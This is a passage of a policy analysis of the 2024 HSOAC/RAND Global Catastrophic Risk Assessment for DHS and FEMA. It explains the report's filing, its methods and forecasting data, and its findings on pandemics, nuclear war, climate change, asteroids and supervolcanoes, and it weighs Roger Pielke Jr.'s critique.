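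Individual members of Congress would also struggle to sue. Senator John Kerry and Representative Jay Inslee tried to join the 2007 case, but the judge refused because the missing reports had injured Congress as a whole rather than either of them. The judge suggested that Congress use hearings, subpoenas and appropriations, or amend the law so that citizens could sue. A whole chamber might have standing, as the House did in a 1998 case about census data, but the House seems very unlikely to sue over an emergency plan.

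### How to check whether DHS has filed a report

The obvious place to look is the public collection of congressionally mandated reports on GovInfo, a Government Publishing Office (GPO) website. Congress ordered the collection in sections 7241 to 7248 of the same defense act. GPO (2023) announced its opening on 12 December 2023, eleven days before the first assessment was due. Agencies must normally send GPO a copy of a report 30 to 60 days after giving it to Congress.

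The assessment is exempt because the law behind the collection excludes any report that an agency must send to certain committees, including Armed Services in either chamber. The law appears in a note to the U.S. Code's *Duties, responsibilities, authority, and reports*. The exclusion depends on who receives a report, not on whether it contains secrets, so it applies even to an assessment that DHS has already published. DHS may still file it voluntarily, as Federal News Network noted when the rules came out.

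The Congressional Record has a similar gap. It lists reports that agencies send to the House or Senate but not those sent directly to committees, according to a memo from the heads of the White House budget office and GPO, *"Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act" Implementation Guidance* (Young and Halpern, 2023). The final report under section 7308 should be easier to trace because it goes to "Congress" and so should appear in both the Record and the public collection. DHS can still keep classified and other protected material out of the public collection.

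An outsider could therefore check in this order:

1. Search the GovInfo collection by agency and by the law's number, Public Law 117-263. FEMA does have reports there, among them FEMA's *2024 National Preparedness Report* (2024). GovInfo's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* also explains how to download a table of on-time and late filings. A report's absence from the table proves little, because GPO has to list missing reports only as far as is practicable.
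2. Search the executive communications on Congress.gov, which are messages from the executive branch and others to the two chambers. The Library of Congress (2024) has published a guide to finding mandated reports this way.
3. Look at *Reports to Be Made to Congress*, a list from the Clerk of the House, to see what is owed. The FDLP, the federal program that sends government documents to libraries, has distributed an edition dated 3 January 2026.
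4. For the assessment, ask the staff of the four committees, or request the cover letter from DHS under the Freedom of Information Act. The letter should show when DHS sent the report.

These searches will not show whether the annexes exist or the exercise has taken place, because neither is a report to Congress. An outsider has to look for evidence of them in FEMA's published plans and exercise schedules, or wait for the final report.

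## How DHS and FEMA had the risk assessment made

Outside researchers carried out the first assessment after FEMA and DHS's research arm, the Science and Technology Directorate, asked the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center (HSOAC) for support. RAND runs HSOAC, a federally funded research center, for DHS under a standing contract, so the department could order the study as a single task. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues' *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) (the 2024 assessment) has 19 authors and runs to 236 pages. Seven authors worked on the common framework and twelve on the hazards, with only one covering asteroids and comets.

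### When Congress received it

RAND announced the assessment in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), on 31 October 2024, 313 days after the Secretary's report to Congress was due. There is no public record of when the four committees received it. The assessment's authors ran their literature searches on 11 September 2023, less than fifteen weeks before the deadline. They were evidently still writing after it, because one passage converts a sum into 2024 dollars. DHS may have briefed the committees or sent them a draft in the meantime, but it could not have sent the finished text on time.

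No separate DHS report has surfaced either. The Act makes the Secretary responsible for the report, but Willis and colleagues say their work informs FEMA's response to the Act and does not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion or policy. DHS most likely just passed their text to the committees. If so, Congress received research that the department had not formally endorsed, unless it did so in a cover letter.

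### From the Act's examples to six hazards

The Act lists five specific hazards and one broad category, emerging technologies, as examples of threats. HSOAC kept the five hazards but narrowed emerging technologies to AI. It covered synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms) under pandemics and left out other emerging technologies, such as nanotechnology. HSOAC used a severe solar storm to illustrate how to sort countermeasures but did not assess the risk of such a storm.

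The assessment started from the hazards that Congress had named in the Act, which was reasonable for a first assessment with a one-year deadline. It could instead have screened a long list of dangers, as Willis and colleagues did for DHS in 2018. The Act's examples might not include the worst danger of the next thirty years. HSOAC conceded that other global risks exist or could emerge at any time, and called for continued scanning for them.

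### How bad is catastrophic?

The Act defines global catastrophic risk without a numerical threshold. Willis and colleagues tied the definition to *civilization collapse*, which they describe as a fairly rapid breakdown of social and political order, usually with mass death, economic decline and disintegrating government. They also counted slower harms, such as damage that builds up as societies hand critical systems over to AI.

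A numerical threshold would have been simpler. A paper submitted to the United Nations' disaster risk office puts the line at ten million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Different analysts can apply such a rule in the same way, but HSOAC pointed out that cancer kills about ten million people every year without threatening civilization, and that the rule ignores the loss of a functioning government. It used the threshold alongside four kinds of consequence:

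- *Mortality*, on a scale from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more".
- *Ecosystem instability*, meaning disruption to the natural systems on which people depend.
- *Societal instability*, meaning economic losses and failures of government.
- *Reduced human capability*, an idea from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum that covers health, bodily safety, social ties and control over one's surroundings.

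The assessment considered the intensity, geographic extent and duration of the last three. It did not combine the four into a score, and it deliberately left human capability without a precise definition.

HSOAC also blurred the Act's distinction between a global setback and a catastrophic incident, which can affect a single area. It quoted the definition of a catastrophic incident to explain what a global setback is. This may help explain why the assessment covers asteroids 30 meters across, which could devastate one city, and hurricanes that climate change has made stronger.

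Existential risk raised a similar problem. Extinction might mean that nobody survives or that too few people do, and some researchers set the threshold at 5,000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work helped start the academic field, also includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose most of their potential. HSOAC quoted the Act's narrower definition but considered losses of well-being and stability as well as deaths.

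### Literature, experts and agencies

The assessment was based on unclassified literature. Its researchers searched journal databases for English-language articles published since January 2013, and looked elsewhere for government and policy papers. In the Web of Science, a large index of scholarly journals, they found 3,669 articles on assessing the risk of global catastrophe, 625 of which concerned at least one of the six hazards. Climate change accounted for 251, asteroids and comets for 178, nuclear war for 114, pandemics for 108, AI for 88 and supervolcanoes for 16, with some articles covering more than one hazard.

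These counts are a rough guide to how much research exists. The asteroid figure is probably too high, because the search accepted any word beginning with "meteor", including "meteorology". The teams also used sources from outside the search results, such as a 1976 fallout calculation in the nuclear chapter.

HSOAC did not convene a panel of experts to produce estimates. Willis and colleagues thank several advisers, including the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who was working with DHS, and Jason Matheny, then RAND's president, who had written about the value of preventing human extinction. The peer reviewers were Debra Knopman and Baruch Fischhoff, a leading researcher on how people perceive risk.

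Few of the Act's federal partners appear in the acknowledgments, which list people from DHS and FEMA and one from the Department of Health and Human Services, but nobody from NASA, the Geological Survey or the Departments of Defense and Energy. DHS may have consulted those agencies itself, and the acknowledgments also include unnamed contributors, but there is no public sign of the broad coordination that the Act describes.

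Making the estimates jointly, as federal agencies did in 2011, takes longer but lets them contribute classified intelligence and unpublished models. Officials who helped produce an assessment may also be more willing to base their plans on it.

### Why HSOAC gave few probabilities

Risk analysts often multiply an event's probability by its consequences. Willis and colleagues did not make this their main method because, for many of these hazards, there is too little evidence for a trustworthy probability. They also thought the hazards arise in such different ways that comparing them by probability would hide more than it revealed.

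HSOAC wrote a *storyline* for each hazard, covering what could cause it, how harm would spread, what people could do at each point, and how good the evidence was. A storyline helps planners find places to intervene even if nobody knows how likely the event is. HSOAC also wanted a method that people with different ethical views could accept. Some utilitarians argue that preventing extinction should come before almost everything else because trillions of people might live in the future, while their critics give more weight to people who are suffering now.

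The assessment used historical frequencies for natural hazards that had left a record. It put the chance of a supervolcanic eruption at 6.7 in 100,000 per year, which over 30 years comes to 1 − (1 − 0.000067)^30, or about 0.2%. Geologists know of 47 such eruptions, but erosion and burial have destroyed the traces of others, so a simple count would be too low. Past frequencies are much less useful for pandemics, because travel and biotechnology are changing the rate. They are no use for a catastrophe caused by AI, because none has happened before.

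*Scenario models* start by assuming that the event happens. In 1976, for example, the physicist Bernard Feld estimated that a one-megaton explosion at ground level could spread lethal fallout over about 2,500 square kilometers. HSOAC calculated from this that about 60,000 such weapons could cover all the land on Earth. This helps check whether nuclear war could cause extinction, but it doesn't estimate how likely a war is.

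Analysts can also estimate the chance of each step that leads to an event. The mathematician Martin Hellman used this method to put the chance of nuclear war at about 1% a year, with a range from 0.3% to 3%. If the yearly chance stays constant, that range becomes roughly 9% to 60% over 30 years, which is too wide to settle many policy arguments.

In *structured expert elicitation*, analysts ask a panel for probabilities, often test the panelists on questions with known answers, and combine the results. HSOAC thought this would probably fall short for new or poorly understood risks. The argument for elicitation is that officials have to set priorities anyway, and if nobody writes down a probability, they will act on private guesses that others cannot check.

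HSOAC's terminology makes the case against elicitation look stronger than it is. Analysts usually use *epistemic* uncertainty for gaps in knowledge, which research can narrow, and *aleatory* uncertainty for chance variation, which it cannot. Willis and colleagues nearly swap the two by defining epistemic uncertainty as covering things that are not knowable, such as the probability of nuclear war. Under the usual definition, evidence and careful judgment can reduce at least part of the uncertainty about that probability.

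The assessment includes other people's estimates for nuclear war without adopting any of them. It apparently misquotes the philosopher Toby Ord, giving his estimate of existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century as 0.01%, when the figure in his book *The Precipice* is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%.

### What a forecasting tournament can add

Most of the nuclear estimates that HSOAC printed came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years. They made forecasts alone, discussed them with fellow experts or fellow superforecasters, and then argued in mixed groups. They could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others.

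A catastrophe meant that at least a tenth of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people survived. The overall medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the nuclear figures come from the 2024 assessment.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 9% |
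| Human extinction by 2100 | 6% | 1% |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.83% |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | 8% | 4% |
| Extinction from nuclear war by 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI, measured in percentage points, and least about nuclear war. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, despite discussion, neither group materially changed the other's views in four months.

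The exact numbers may be unreliable. People who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others, so their general outlook on the world probably influenced their answers. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out. The wording of questions can also change the answers. In a related survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to wording, but nobody had tested them.

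Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, three of the researchers behind the tournament, had anticipated part of the problem in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). They warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because forecasters wait too long to learn whether they were right and good short-term stand-ins are hard to find.

The first results support this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that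 remove carbon dioxide from the air. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so it does not show which group to trust on extinction.

The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but not clearly more accurate than extending the current trend. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament as its "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, though it acknowledges how much the two groups disagree.

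The tournament supports HSOAC's doubts about precise probabilities, but rough ones can still be useful. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 at 0.83%. Even that is more than four times the chance of a supervolcanic eruption over a similar period, and many such eruptions might kill far fewer than a tenth of humanity. HSOAC could have kept its storylines and also published ranges for each hazard, explaining who disagreed and why.

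### Trends, evidence and interactions

To judge whether each risk would rise or fall over the next decade, Willis and colleagues listed and weighed the forces pushing it each way. They concluded that overall global catastrophic risk is likely to increase. This is also a judgment, because without probabilities they could not add the hazards together. It is fairly safe, since the hazards they rated steady or falling, supervolcanoes and asteroids, are so rare that they contribute little to the total. Their verdict on AI is less clear, because they marked the risk as increasing in a table but wrote beside it that the change is hard to determine with any confidence.

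The assessment charts each hazard by the quality of the evidence and the geographic extent of the damage. The positions reflect the authors' reading of the literature, and the chart has no numerical scale. The assessment also rates confidence in each stage between an event and its final outcome. It expresses high confidence that people recover from lesser disasters and that extinction is permanent, and medium confidence in the understanding of how people recover from catastrophes. Confidence is low for the remaining stages, including how a catastrophe turns into the collapse of civilization. That is a serious gap, because the Act is largely about events that could set civilization back. Low confidence means that the understanding could easily change, not that collapse is unlikely.

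HSOAC limited the hazard chapters mostly to direct effects and discussed interactions in the final chapter. For instance, a pandemic might raise the risk of war or leave governments too weak to deflect an asteroid. HSOAC had little research on interactions to draw on. The Web of Science search found only ten articles that combined AI with nuclear war and six that combined AI with pandemics.

An example shows what numerical estimates could add. Suppose a war and a pandemic each have a 5% chance of happening over 30 years, independently of each other. The chance of at least one is 9.75%, and the chance of both is 0.25%. If a war would instead raise the chance of the pandemic from 5% to 20%, the chance of at least one is still 9.75%, but the chance of both rises to 1%. Estimating only the chance of at least one catastrophe could therefore miss a fourfold increase in the chance of both. Planners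 can learn about such combinations from HSOAC's descriptions, but cannot tell from them which ones deserve the most attention.

### What planners can do with the result

The 2024 assessment gives planners a consistent account of how each hazard could cause harm and where the research is thin. It is much less useful for deciding how to divide a budget between hazards such as pandemics and asteroids. It also lacks an overall figure that the next assessment, due in 2033, could use to measure change. HSOAC acknowledged some of these limits. It regarded its work as the early stages of managing risk, and left others to decide which risks are tolerable and what to do about them.

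The emphasis on evidence also affects the advice. Willis and colleagues recommend developing plans where the evidence is adequate, and their examples are smaller asteroids, the regional effects of eruptions, and natural hazards that climate change may worsen. DHS and FEMA already know how to prepare for such disasters, but globally these are among the least dangerous events in the assessment. Willis and colleagues also warn against looking only at risks with good evidence. For dangers with weaker evidence, such as engineered pandemics, they recommend testing plans against a wide range of scenarios. FEMA can do that without knowing any probabilities, though it would still have to choose which scenarios to prepare for first.

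## What the assessment found on pandemics, nuclear war, climate, asteroids and supervolcanoes

Willis and colleagues expect human activity to raise the risk from pandemics, nuclear war and climate change over the next decade. They expect the risk from supervolcanoes to stay the same and the risk from asteroids to fall as astronomers find more of them. (They also think AI is becoming more dangerous, but have little confidence about how much.) Of the five hazards, they expect only a very large asteroid or comet would wipe out humanity if nobody prepared for it. They estimate that some people would survive the other four, although a nuclear war or a supervolcanic eruption could kill billions.

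| Hazard | Likelihood | Deaths | Chance of extinction | Next decade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandemics | One like COVID-19 every 25 to 50 years; no figure for engineered ones | 200 million in one example | Little precedent, but very uncertain | Rising |
| Nuclear war | No figure adopted; other people's run from negligible to over 80% this century | Hundreds of millions directly, possibly billions indirectly | Unlikely unless someone sets out to cause it | Rising |
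| Climate change | Over 90% for passing 2°C this century, about 1% for passing 4°C | 529,000 a year by 2050 | Low but not zero | Rising |
| Asteroids and comets | One 3 km across every 10 million years | Tens of thousands from a small one near a city; everyone from one 10 km across | Real for the largest | Falling for asteroids, steady for comets |
| Supervolcanoes | One eruption every 15,000 years | Hundreds of millions to billions | No figure | Steady |

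The death tolls are hard to compare because the pandemic figure is an example calculation, the climate figure is a yearly rate, and the supervolcano range is a low-confidence estimate.

Much of the worldwide death toll from a nuclear war, a large asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption would come from famine. Each would put soot, dust or sulfur high into the atmosphere, blocking sunlight for years and ruining harvests even in countries not directly hit. A plan for feeding people through several failed harvests would therefore help with all three.

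### Pandemics

An outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other person on average, and dies out if the average stays below one. Air travel can then carry it around the world. Willis and colleagues think the most likely cause of a pandemic is a respiratory virus that stores its genes in a single strand of RNA. Such viruses spread easily and mutate quickly, which helps them move from animals to people.

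The assessment estimates that natural pandemics could become two to four times as frequent by 2100, because people are moving into wild habitats, traveling more and changing the climate. About a hundred years separated the 1918 influenza from COVID-19, so it projects a pandemic on that scale every 25 to 50 years from now on. If the rate stayed constant, the chance of at least one over 30 years would be 45% to 71%, compared with 26% at the old rate. The old rate comes from the gap between just two pandemics, so all these figures are rough.

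Most such pandemics would fall far short of ending civilization. The assessment cites an estimate that an influenza pandemic killing at least 8 people in every 10,000, or about 6 million worldwide, has a 1% chance of occurring in any one year. The yearly chance of one as deadly as the 1918 influenza is below 0.02%, or at most 0.6% over 30 years. According to the same estimate, the 1918 virus killed 111 to 555 people in every 10,000, which would be 89 million to 444 million deaths in today's population of 8 billion.

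Willis and colleagues also made their own estimates of pandemic deaths. If a quarter of the world caught a disease that killed a tenth of those infected, 200 million people would die, which they thought would probably not threaten humanity's existence. If a disease killed the same share of people as the first years of the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century, 2 billion to 2.5 billion would die out of a future population of 10 billion. They warned against taking that figure literally, because medicine and public health have improved so much since then.

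These examples give a sense of scale but do not set an upper limit. Untreated rabies kills nearly everyone who develops it, and chickenpox can reach over 95% of a population, but no known disease is both that deadly and that widespread. Synthetic biology is a worry because someone might use it to create such a disease.

Willis and colleagues gave no probability of their own for an engineered pandemic, because there are few precedents and the intentions of a possible attacker are hard to judge. The estimates they collected from others are far apart:

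- Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who study biological risk, reported a yearly chance of between 0.016% and 0.8% that a laboratory accident somewhere in the world would start a pandemic. Over 30 years, that is between 0.5% and 21%.
- The same two researchers put the chance of extinction from biological warfare at 1 in 2 million per year, or about 0.005% over a century.
- Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the next century at 1 in 30, or 3.3%.

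Ord's estimate covers more than warfare and includes futures in which people survive but never recover, but those differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 600-fold. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledged that their figures, based on historical data, miss the main source of future risk, which is technology that could let many more people build advanced weapons.

The assessment gives reasons why it would be difficult to cause a pandemic deliberately. An attacker would have to obtain a pathogen, process it, turn it into a weapon, plan an attack and carry it out, and failure at any step would probably ruin the attempt. Scientists still cannot reliably predict how a change in a virus's genes will change its behavior. In one experiment, researchers made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, but the virus did not kill them. A virus that did start to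 spread would keep mutating and might become milder or less contagious.

Willis and colleagues expect scientists to overcome many, if not most, of these technical obstacles within about 30 years, the period for which the Act requires risk estimates. They rank natural pandemics as the greatest danger for the next decade but think deliberately caused ones could become about as dangerous by 2100. They cite a 2023 RAND study in which AI models made mistakes about choosing and obtaining a pathogen. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the study is weak evidence about the danger today.

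The assessment's low ranking of laboratory accidents is less convincing. It assumes that governments and laboratories will keep up good safety measures, but the same chapter describes a growing number of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, some without the necessary precautions. According to the chapter, US intelligence agencies consider a laboratory accident one of two plausible origins of COVID-19.

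The suggested countermeasures are to protect wild habitats, prevent unsafe experiments and the misuse of biotechnology, vaccinate against the most likely threats, and develop drugs and vaccines faster. Officials would also need to communicate better and regain public trust, because quarantines and vaccines only work if people cooperate.

### Nuclear war

A nuclear explosion kills with blast, heat and radiation. Cold War models often predicted hundreds of millions of immediate deaths from an all-out nuclear war between the superpowers, and even a limited war could kill tens of millions. Countries outside the war would suffer mainly through *nuclear winter*. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it could stay for years and would absorb sunlight. Temperatures and rainfall would drop, and crops would fail.

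Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war range from negligible to more than 80% for this century, and HSOAC adopted none of them. Past cases are rare, and the risk can change quickly because it depends on what a few leaders decide.

The effect on the climate is also uncertain, because scientists disagree about how much soot would reach the stratosphere and how much sunlight it would absorb. Willis and colleagues worked through an extreme case in which 50 bombs hit each of the world's 31 cities with more than 10 million people, or 1,550 bombs in all. Each bomb has a yield of 15 kilotons, roughly that of the Hiroshima bomb. Burning cities might produce up to 5.22 million tonnes of soot each:

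- If nearly all of it rose into the stratosphere, the total would be about 162 million tonnes.
- If only 6% did, as one study suggests, the total would be less than 10 million tonnes.

They compared these totals with the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, which put between 750 million and 2,500 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, at least four times their worst case. They concluded that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction unless someone designs and uses weapons for that purpose. To produce enough soot, attackers would have to hit every city of more than a million people, and each one would have to burn in the worst possible way.

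This is a reasonable argument against extinction, but not against the collapse of civilization. The assessment quotes Alan Robock, a leading researcher on nuclear winter, who doubts that humanity could wipe itself out this way but said that afterward "you wouldn't have any civilization". The assessment's summary table is more alarming than the chapter it summarizes, because it lists human extinction as a possible result of the ecological damage but omits the chapter's condition that someone must be trying to cause it.

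The 17-fold gap between the two soot totals matters for planning food supplies because it could be the difference between a few poor harvests and several years with almost no harvest.

Even without a nuclear winter, survivors in a country under attack would struggle to get supplies. In the 1960s, the Pentagon analyst Alain Enthoven calculated that an American strike big enough to kill a quarter of the Soviet population would also destroy half of Soviet industry. A bomb exploding high above the atmosphere might hurt almost nobody directly, but its electromagnetic pulse could damage power grids and electronics across a continent.

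Willis and colleagues think the risk of nuclear war is rising because relations between nuclear powers have worsened and China is expanding its arsenal. To make war less likely, they suggest easing international tensions and reducing the number and power of weapons. To limit the damage, they list missile defenses, bomb shelters, evacuation, stockpiles of food and medicine, and arrangements to keep the government running.

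They also list "counterforce", which means destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can fire them. They don't mention in their summary of countermeasures that a country that fears such a strike has a reason to fire first.

### Climate change

Climate change could become a global catastrophe if many disasters happened at once, or if one set off others, as when a drought causes food shortages, migration and then war. Greenhouse gases trap heat, which raises sea levels, dries out some regions and floods others, and damages the ecosystems that supply food and water. Willis and colleagues think any one of these effects might devastate a region without endangering civilization.

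Using a United Nations report, they give these chances for warming this century, assuming that governments keep to current policies and commitments:

| Warming above preindustrial temperatures | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| Less than 1.5°C | 0% |
| 1.5 to 2°C | 7% |
| 2 to 2.5°C | 37% |
| 2.5 to 3°C | 36% |
| 3 to 4°C | 19% |
| More than 4°C | 1% |

The assessment's summary gives only the chances of warming passing 2°C, which it describes as catastrophic for some regions but not for the world, and 4°C, which might be catastrophic globally. It leaves out the one-in-five chance of warming above 3°C, which is unfortunate because nobody knows exactly where between 2°C and 4°C regional disasters would start to add up to a global one.

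The estimates for particular dangers span very wide ranges. The estimated yearly chance that harvests fail in several of the world's main farming regions ranges from 0.25% to 50%, depending on the crop, the regions and the method. For an irreversible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet within 200 years, the range is 5% to 100%. Willis and colleagues note that estimates of this kind have generally risen as the science has improved.

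The assessment cites a World Health Organization estimate that climate change will cause 250,000 extra deaths a year by mid-century, and a later projection of 529,000 a year by 2050, with an upper limit of 736,000. The later projection comes from a study of food production, so deaths from heat and storms would probably add to it. Most studies project that climate change will reduce the world's output by 1% to 2% in 2100, or $4 trillion to $8 trillion that year. Some recent studies put the loss at 10% to 20%, and a few at more than half.

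Whether these losses amount to a catastrophe depends on the threshold. For climate deaths, the assessment uses another study's threshold of a quarter of the population, or about 2 billion people today. Even 736,000 deaths a year for a century would fall far short of that, at about 74 million. But the losses would meet the lower threshold that HSOAC discusses in its opening chapters, which is ten million deaths or $10 trillion. Deaths at the rate projected for 2050 would pass ten million in 19 years, and economic losses at the rate projected for 2100 would pass $10 trillion within three years.

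The 2 billion threshold is also much higher than any the assessment applies to the other hazards. The example pandemic, with 200 million deaths, would reach only a tenth of it. The assessment therefore shows only that climate change probably will not kill billions, not that it is less dangerous than a pandemic.

The risk from climate change will keep growing until at least 2050 whatever governments do, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time and ice sheets and oceans respond slowly. Willis and colleagues consider a global catastrophe unlikely by 2050, but they report that some scientists warn 2 to 3°C of warming by then could make one unavoidable later. They date that much warming to 2100 in one passage and to mid-century in another, an inconsistency that matters because the assessment is supposed to cover the next 30 years.

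The main countermeasure is to cut emissions. Governments could also remove carbon dioxide from the air, strengthen infrastructure, breed hardier crops and move people away from threatened coasts. Reflecting sunlight back into space might cool the planet, but the technique is experimental and could cause new climate problems.

### Roger Pielke Jr.'s reading of the climate findings

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, reviewed the assessment in his newsletter, The Honest Broker, on 13 November 2024. He called it "well done" and said it reached several important conclusions and one surprising one. He did not say which one was surprising, but he almost certainly meant the finding that climate change is not an existential risk, because he spent the rest of the article on it.

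The assessment's finding on climate change contradicts what officials had said. Pielke pointed out that the President and many federal agencies had called climate change an existential threat. He wrote that the assessment did not acknowledge this, which he thought was probably smart politics, though a footnote does mention that Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, had used the term.

Pielke is right about the main point, if "existential" means human extinction, as it does in the Act. Willis and colleagues found no study suggesting that a single climate disaster could kill a quarter of humanity, and no indirect route to so many deaths, such as a collapse of the global food supply. But their wording is more cautious than his. They describe the chance that the warming now projected for this century would threaten civilization or human existence as "low, but not zero".

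He overstated the case when he wrote that the risks are local and regional, not global. As support, he quoted the assessment's statement that any one effect of climate change might not amount to a global catastrophe. A few sentences later, Willis and colleagues add that a series of climate disasters around the world could together amount to one, either directly or by straining natural systems until a small shock pushes them past a tipping point. They also describe four ways climate change could cause a global catastrophe: a surge in fossil fuel use, a climate more sensitive than expected, ice sheets or ecosystems that collapse at lower temperatures, and disasters that set off others. They consider these either unlikely or highly uncertain, but not impossible.

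The assessment reports the most pessimistic economic studies beside the milder ones. It explains the higher figures partly by those studies' attempt to count more kinds of damage, which is little reason to reject them. The Honest Broker also says the assessment largely rejects these studies, but that description is less accurate.

In his footnotes, Pielke contrasts the assessment with the National Climate Assessment, a separate federal report that he thinks political appointees and activist groups influenced too much. He attributes the better result to HSOAC's independence. But Willis and colleagues used material from the National Climate Assessment, including its account of past climate disasters in the United States.

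The Honest Broker's most useful suggestion is to produce a new assessment every year or two, instead of every ten years as the Act requires. A full assessment that often is probably excessive for volcanoes, whose risk barely changes. It makes more sense for nuclear war and synthetic biology, where an estimate can become useless within a few years.

Pielke worries more broadly that people prepare for familiar dangers and neglect the rest. Climate change already gets a great deal of attention, so he is more afraid of hazards that do not. He cited COVID-19 as a disaster that followed long neglect. The example is imperfect, because federal officials had included a severe influenza pandemic in their 2011 national risk assessment. The government had recognized the danger but had not prepared well enough for it.

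### Asteroids and comets

A small asteroid destroys whatever is beneath it with blast and heat. A large one also throws debris into the atmosphere and starts enormous fires, and the soot can change the climate for years. Willis and colleagues estimate that slight worldwide effects begin at a diameter of about 140 meters, and catastrophic ones at about 1 kilometer.

| Diameter | Area of devastation | Average interval | Chance over 30 years |
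| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 30 m | A city | 100 years | 26% |
| About 300 m | A country | 100,000 years | 0.03% |
| About 3 km | The world | 10 million years | 0.0003% |

The last column, which follows from the intervals, probably overstates the danger from the largest asteroids, because astronomers have already found most of those more than 1 kilometer across and know that none will hit the Earth for at least a century. The remaining danger comes from the few they have missed and from comets. Comets account for less than 1% of the total impact risk, but they tend to be bigger and faster than asteroids, and astronomers may spot one only months or a few years before it arrives.

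Even the 26% figure is less alarming than it looks, since most of the Earth's surface is ocean or thinly populated. The object that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 was about 18 meters across and injured more than a thousand people, mainly by breaking windows across the city. In one simulation, an asteroid 60 to 80 meters across exploded near a medium-sized American city with the force of 11 million tons of TNT, probably killing tens of thousands of people. In another, a 700-meter asteroid hit northwest Africa and caused millions of immediate casualties.

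The main uncertainty is how many smaller asteroids are still undiscovered. Congress ordered NASA to find 90% of those over 140 meters by 2020, but many objects less than a kilometer across remain unknown. Astronomers can usually predict the date of an impact early, but they may not know the exact place until days or weeks beforehand. Emergency managers might therefore have to choose between evacuating a huge area early and a smaller one in a hurry.

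What anyone can do depends mostly on the warning time:

- With a few hours' warning, people could take shelter or flee, much as they do before a tornado.
- With days or weeks, officials could organize evacuations and bring in supplies, as they do before a hurricane.
- With several years, a space agency could send a spacecraft to hit the asteroid and nudge it off course. NASA tested this in 2022 with its DART mission, the only method that anyone has tried on a real asteroid.
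- With decades, a spacecraft could fly beside the asteroid and slowly pull it aside by gravity, or push it with a beam of ions.

A nuclear explosion near the asteroid would push it harder than a collision with a spacecraft of the same mass, and could also break it apart. An explosion might therefore work with less warning, but testing or using a nuclear device would raise difficult legal and diplomatic problems.

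Willis and colleagues think the asteroid risk is falling because telescopes and spacecraft keep improving, but they could not say by how much, since nobody knows how many dangerous asteroids are left to find. FEMA is better prepared for an impact than one might expect for such a rare hazard, having rehearsed one with NASA four times between 2013 and 2022.

### Supervolcanoes

A supervolcanic eruption throws out at least 1,000 cubic kilometers of material within days or weeks, about a hundred times as much as Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines did in 1991. Avalanches of hot gas and rock would kill nearly everyone within about 100 kilometers, and ash would fall for thousands of kilometers beyond that. Willis and colleagues expect these regional effects to kill between tens of thousands and tens of millions of people, depending on where the volcano is.

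An eruption at Yellowstone, in the northwestern United States, would be particularly bad for the food supply. An eruption there 2.1 million years ago spread ash over almost all of what is now the United States west of the Mississippi. A similar eruption in the central United States might destroy 95% of American corn and soybeans, possibly for several seasons. The country grows about 32% of the world's corn and 28% of its soybeans.

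The wider danger comes from sulfur dioxide, which forms tiny droplets of sulfuric acid in the stratosphere. The droplets reflect sunlight and can spread around the world. Pinatubo's sulfur cooled the Earth by about 0.5°C for a year. The assessment suggests that a large eruption might cool it by 1 to 2°C, with changes of up to 4°C in some regions, and weaken the monsoons that much of Asia and Africa depends on. It estimates deaths from the resulting hunger at hundreds of millions to billions.

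This is the assessment's least reliable number for any of the five hazards. Willis and colleagues gave it low confidence because they found almost no peer-reviewed work on it, only speculation and rules of thumb about lost crops. The amount of sulfur an eruption would release is uncertain by a factor of ten, and the effect also depends on the volcano's latitude and perhaps on the season.

The likelihood of a supervolcanic eruption is better understood but still uncertain. Early studies of old volcanic deposits put the interval between eruptions as high as 714,000 years. Later studies accounted for eroded or undiscovered deposits and estimated about 17,000 years, with a plausible range of 5,200 to 48,000. A separate method, based on volcanic sulfur layers found in both Greenland and Antarctic ice, gives 14,300 years.

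HSOAC settled on an interval of 15,000 years, which it calls its best estimate in one place and the shortest likely interval in another. That interval implies a 0.2% risk over 30 years, but if it is the shortest likely one, the true risk is lower.

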